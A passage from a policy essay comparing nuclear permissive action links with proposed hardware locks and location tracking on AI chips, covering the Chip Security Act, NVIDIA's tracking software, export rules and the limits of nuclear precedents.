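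The committee's version is looser. Its text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year and counts "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism, so Commerce could choose inspections and require nothing new in the chip. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company expecting an audit could move the evidence beforehand, and notes that nuclear inspectors guard against this by arriving unannounced or at short notice.

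Supporters insist that none of this is a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause does not forbid such mechanisms, although the group concludes that the bill does. A manufacturer could still install a kill switch, and a later law could require one. The clause also predates the committee's changes of March 2026.

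The Senate version goes beyond location checks by having the Commerce Department spend up to a year studying further measures, including tamper prevention and workload verification (confirming what a chip is computing). If Commerce found such measures appropriate, it could require them within another two years. Workload verification could still be a form of reporting, but together with tamper prevention it would provide much of what a real lock needs. A foreign buyer therefore has some reason to see location checks as a first step.

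Industry's objections have softened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that they could track the chips. The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment.

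On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The tool verifies the identity and location of chips for government audits and already covers more than 100,000 of them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool uses server data and signal delays. NVIDIA gave no start date. The requirement is consistent with NVIDIA's opposition to kill switches, since the tool as described only reports on chips. It fits less well with the company's 2025 argument that acceptable tools are optional and under the user's control.

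Three days later NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The same day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal, the attached version requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring. As of 4 December Congress had not passed the defence bill, so the Act was not yet law.

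An American rule already in force requires companies to get licences for some uses and exports of advanced chips, but the chips will run without one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's changes of 19 November. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many buyers with American headquarters.

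The five-country requirement is a good test of the claim that better checks would allow narrower export controls. Commerce cited the risk that chips would be diverted from those countries, and the rule burdens honest buyers along with smugglers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks the government must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes customers towards Chinese suppliers, or approve more sales and tolerate smuggling. With checks, it could approve more sales and concentrate on the chips that went missing, a bargain similar to the one that persuaded American generals to accept locks on nuclear weapons.

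So far Congress has not offered chip companies the same bargain. Along with the checks, the defence bill would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Scott told Huang's hearing that the door to China must be locked and "the key must be thrown away". The checks could still lead Commerce to relax its rules for countries such as Malaysia, but the bills as reported do not commit it to that.

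## What decides whether the comparison holds

Whether permissive action links (PALs) are a good guide to chip locks depends on how long a lock can withstand an owner who wants to break it, whether operators will keep it switched on, and how much a historical case can prove.

### A lock in hostile hands

In *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported a general belief that a thief with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory still could not detonate a weapon fitted with one of the newest PALs without the code. In 1989 Dan Caldwell and Peter Zimmerman quoted a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to taking out tonsils "from the wrong end". Admiral Gerald Miller had been more careful in 1976, telling Congress only that PALs reduced the probability of an unauthorised detonation.

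All of them were talking about weapons kept behind fences and guards. If one went missing, the US government would have started searching at once, so the lock had to hold only until someone recovered or destroyed the weapon. No thief is publicly known to have kept an American nuclear weapon long enough to test the claim. An AI chip, by contrast, may spend its whole working life in a building owned by the person who wants to unlock it.

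Someone attacking the lock on an AI chip can also buy spares. A smuggler with 10,000 chips can destroy a hundred of them learning how the lock works and still have 99% of the stock, whereas a thief who ruins a stolen warhead while attacking its lock probably has no other.

How strong the lock must be depends on the attacker. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, adopt three settings from the full CNAS report:

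- **Minimally adversarial:** attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery.
- **Covertly adversarial:** attackers will spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught.
- **Openly adversarial:** attackers will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out.

A foreign army that overruns an airbase is openly adversarial. Protecting nuclear weapons against one was the hardest of the objectives that Jerome Wiesner set out for Kennedy in 1962, and the hardware of the time could not do it. A cloud company in Malaysia that expects inspectors has good reason to cheat only covertly, if at all, but a buyer of smuggled chips in a country that will not admit American inspectors has much less reason to hide its cheating. Export control, the near-term use that advocates propose most often, therefore includes some of the hardest cases.

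Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governments should aim for tamper-evident hardware, on the model of nuclear inspections. If a government attacked its own chips in breach of a treaty, inspectors would later find the traces. This is sensible for a treaty with inspections, but tamper evidence is no use on a chip that no inspector will ever see. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technical mechanisms that are not ready. A lock therefore has to be strongest where the owner keeps inspectors out.

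Today's commercial hardware does not meet that standard. O'Gara and colleagues explain that chip security has mostly protected users' secrets from outsiders, whereas a licence has to work against the user. Ansari quotes a RAND Corporation report that says the security features on NVIDIA's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

Purpose-built designs may do better, but Ansari reports that as of April 2026 nobody had fabricated either the flexHEG or Petrie's embedded off-switch, or tested them against physical attack. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each of Petrie's security blocks once designers add the usual defences. This may matter less than it seems, because even if each block needed ten times as many, 10,000 blocks would use 4 billion transistors, or 5% of the H100's total, which is expensive but not prohibitive.

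Petrie also sets an easier goal than the designers of PALs did. The locks need to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, not of every chip. The main attacker Petrie has in mind is a secret private project with about $1 billion. That is $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, so the project could afford a fairly expensive attack if it could repeat it quickly. But a single laboratory that could attack only one chip a day would need 27 years to get through all 10,000.

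Ansari thinks attacking thousands of chips one by one would be uneconomic even for a government. The more serious danger is that someone inserts a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. A stolen signing key would do similar damage.

For chips, then, the cost of unlocking the ten-thousandth matters far more than the cost of unlocking the first. The history of PALs provides no estimate of that cost. A good test would give independent teams prototype chips, plenty of spares, a large budget and at least a year, and record how quickly the cost per chip fell after the first success. CNAS has suggested starting modestly, with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security hardware of current AI chips. If the cost of unlocking each chip stayed well above the chip's value, the lock would meet Petrie's goal even though it would fail as a PAL.

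### Whether operators would leave it on

PALs and dead-man's switches both block a device until permission arrives, but once a valid code has opened a PAL, the crew needs nothing more from headquarters to arm the weapon. A chip with a dead-man's switch must keep receiving new permissions to run, so any long interruption in those permissions will stop it.

The length of the licence determines how long a data centre can keep running after it loses its network connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would give operators time to repair the connection or bring in new licences by satellite or on a storage device. A 30-day licence would keep a data centre running through a month without a network, but it could also let it run for up to a month after a regulator decided to stop it. A one-day licence would let the regulator stop it within a day, but a two-day network failure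 would also shut it down.

A chip of Petrie's design needs a new licence whenever it restarts, so a longer licence would not help after a power cut. That requirement works well against thieves, who have to unplug a chip to carry it away. But if an earthquake or a war cut both a data centre's power and its network, the chips could not restart until someone brought new licences.

A data centre's operator would strongly want a signing key on the premises. That would solve the problem but remove most of the restraint, much as the code of eight zeros did for the Minuteman crews. Nuclear planners knew this dilemma. Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1987 that distributing PAL codes too widely could weaken control, while keeping them in too few places meant they might not survive an attack. Some air bases apparently keep the codes on site in encrypted form, so they cannot be used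 without a further message. A data centre might have a sealed emergency device that could sign only a week's licences, but engineers would have to protect it at least as well as the chips.

Losing every copy of the keys would be worse for chips than for weapons, because the weapons plant can rebuild the weapons. Nobody could change the public keys in Petrie's chips, so without the matching private keys the chips would never run again. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

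Splitting the authority among several keyholders does not remove this trade-off. If there are five keys without backups, and any three can license a chip, a thief needs three keys, and losing three would lock the chips permanently. If a licence requires four keys, a thief needs four, but losing only two would lock the chips permanently.

A gentler lock might slow the chip down instead of stopping it. In the RAND scheme that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its performance. That is only slightly better for the user than a full stop, since a day's work would take more than three months. Intel already sells processors on which customers pay for a licence to unlock certain functions, so buyers will accept some locks in commercial hardware. But an AI company whose licences ran out would lose nearly all the performance it had paid for, whereas a customer who declines Intel's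 licence only misses some extra functions.

Some security-conscious operators keep their data centres disconnected from outside networks, but Petrie's scheme requires about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to leave each chip with every licence request. Petrie acknowledges that operators may worry about secrets leaving by the same route.

The nuclear record is discouraging, since Strategic Air Command appears to have neutralised its locks and the Navy mostly avoided having any. A year-long trial of licences on a commercial cluster, with deliberate network and power failures, could provide better evidence. The organisers should count both the hours lost and the exemptions that operators asked for and got, because a lock could have an excellent reliability record only because half the chips were exempt.

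### How long installation would take

Drawing on CNAS, Ansari allows four years for the new chips to become widespread after they are developed, which makes five and a half to eight years in all. A programme that began in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, would finish between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. If it took fourteen years, as PALs did in Europe, it would finish in 2040. Governments can impose a lock only while a few companies make the best chips, and Ansari guesses that this concentration could weaken by about 2032, or by about 2036 on a more optimistic view.

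Research accounted for little of the PAL delay, since Livermore demonstrated a working self-disabling weapon about twelve years before installation finished. This supports a claim in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that adoption, not technical feasibility, is the main limit on governing AI through hardware. The paper is probably too confident about the technology, because the strongest designs have not been built. But the PAL programme suggests that most of the delay could come after a prototype works.

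Chips would be easier to lock than nuclear weapons in one respect, because new chips could soon supply most of the computing power. The Pentagon had to fit locks to weapons it already had and meant to keep. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, the total would grow about 28-fold in four years. If every new chip had a lock, the older, unlocked chips would then supply less than 4% of it.

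That 4% would still provide as much computing power as all of NVIDIA's chips did when the locks were introduced, so the locks would limit growth long before they limited what people could already do. The owners of those chips could still train any model that was possible then, and they could do more with the same chips as training methods improved.

### What a precedent can prove

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised officials to list the similarities and differences between a past case and a present one before relying on the past case. Which differences matter depends on what the precedent is supposed to show.

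Sastry and colleagues use PALs to show that a government has put locks on vital devices before. One case is enough for this purpose, and it hardly matters who owned the weapons. The United States accepted the risk of such locks for decades, which counts against the view that no government would.

Borrowing a design requires more, because the reason it worked for weapons must also hold for chips. A weapon that disables itself after tampering frustrates a thief who has only one. The same response in a chip does less against an owner with thousands, so it needs another defence as well, such as Petrie's many separate blocks.

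Political acceptance of chip locks is even harder to predict from PALs. The American government was locking its own weapons, and its generals got something in return. The Soviet Union rejected the technology even though it would have kept full control of the locks.

Other nuclear precedents in this literature involve agreements between rivals, but they work differently:

| Precedent | Whose activity it covers | Effect | Nearest AI proposal |
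|---|---|---|---|
| PALs | The owner's own weapons | Prevents use | Operating licence |
| Seismometers | Other states' nuclear tests | Detects | Reports of large training runs |
| Covered warheads | A rival's missiles | Allows counting, hides the design | Privacy-preserving checks |
| Non-proliferation inspections | Member states' nuclear material | Detects | Chip registries and data-centre inspections |

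Tim Fist, a co-author of the CNAS report, chose seismometers as his nuclear comparison. *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) quotes his argument that the network for detecting underground nuclear tests underpins the treaties that limit them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the international monitoring system detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Rivals also helped to develop the detection methods. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a joint American and Soviet experiment in 1988.

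Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests is better evidence than PALs that hostile governments can agree on monitoring technology. But a seismometer cannot stop a test, so the parallel is with chips that report their activity. Even that parallel is imperfect, because a large explosion shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the tester cooperates, while a training run leaves far less for outsiders to detect.

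Under New START, the 2010 arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without learning how they were made, so the host opened the front of the missile and put a soft cover over the warheads. Baker takes this as a sign that states will let inspectors close to their secrets if precautions are good enough. The design lesson is to reveal one fact and hide the rest, as a flexHEG's guarantee processor would try to do when reporting the size of a training run.

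An inspector can see for himself that there are three objects under a cover, but he can believe a chip's report only if he trusts the chip's hardware. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stresses that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argues that a nuclear inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but that permitted and forbidden computations leave no physical traces to tell them apart.

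Inspectors could still count the chips and examine the buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare nuclear plants with their declared designs. Similar checks could confirm that a data centre had no hidden room full of chips.

Some proposals would copy the institutions as well. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement on advanced chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear and chemical treaties to propose a global "pause button" that would include chip licences.

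Baker tests such comparisons more carefully than most, asking for each difficulty an AI treaty would face whether some nuclear agreement faced a similar or greater one and still won acceptance and worked. Governments may not want to disclose where their data centres are, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Baker concludes that the main foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be manageable if engineers first develop secure, private and affordable ways to check the chips, and if governments set up a limited system that they can later strengthen. Baker therefore assumes that there is a good answer to the question about tampering.

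Baker also describes failures. The early inspection system concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb through a secret programme in buildings next to its declared sites. Outsiders discovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, and many states then agreed to stronger inspections. Baker cites earlier studies by Matthijs Maas, on what nuclear history implies for military AI, and by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, on the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The plan would have required rivals to give up control of a technology they badly wanted, so it is a closer precedent than PALs for a chip licence that several governments would share.

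If governments cooperate out of fear, the choice of precedent may not matter much. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) attributes American arms cooperation with the Soviet Union and China to self-preservation. Baker thought in 2023 that AI security was a fairly low priority for states, so they would not accept verification as costly as that for nuclear weapons, but that this could change as the risks became more pressing.

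Some chip proposals would go further than governments went with nuclear technology, even when those governments were frightened. Ansari notes that the IAEA works with its members' consent and cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely. PALs let Washington withhold the use of weapons from afar, but only weapons it owned. A licence over a rival's data centres would give a government remote control of hardware it does not own, which none of these nuclear precedents did.

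Only an actual agreement could show whether rivals would accept the combination, and it would probably have to start small. According to Baker, all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. An AI agreement might begin with reports on a few large data centres, with no power to stop them. If governments lived with the reports for some years and then agreed to add a lock, that would be much better evidence than anything in the history of PALs.
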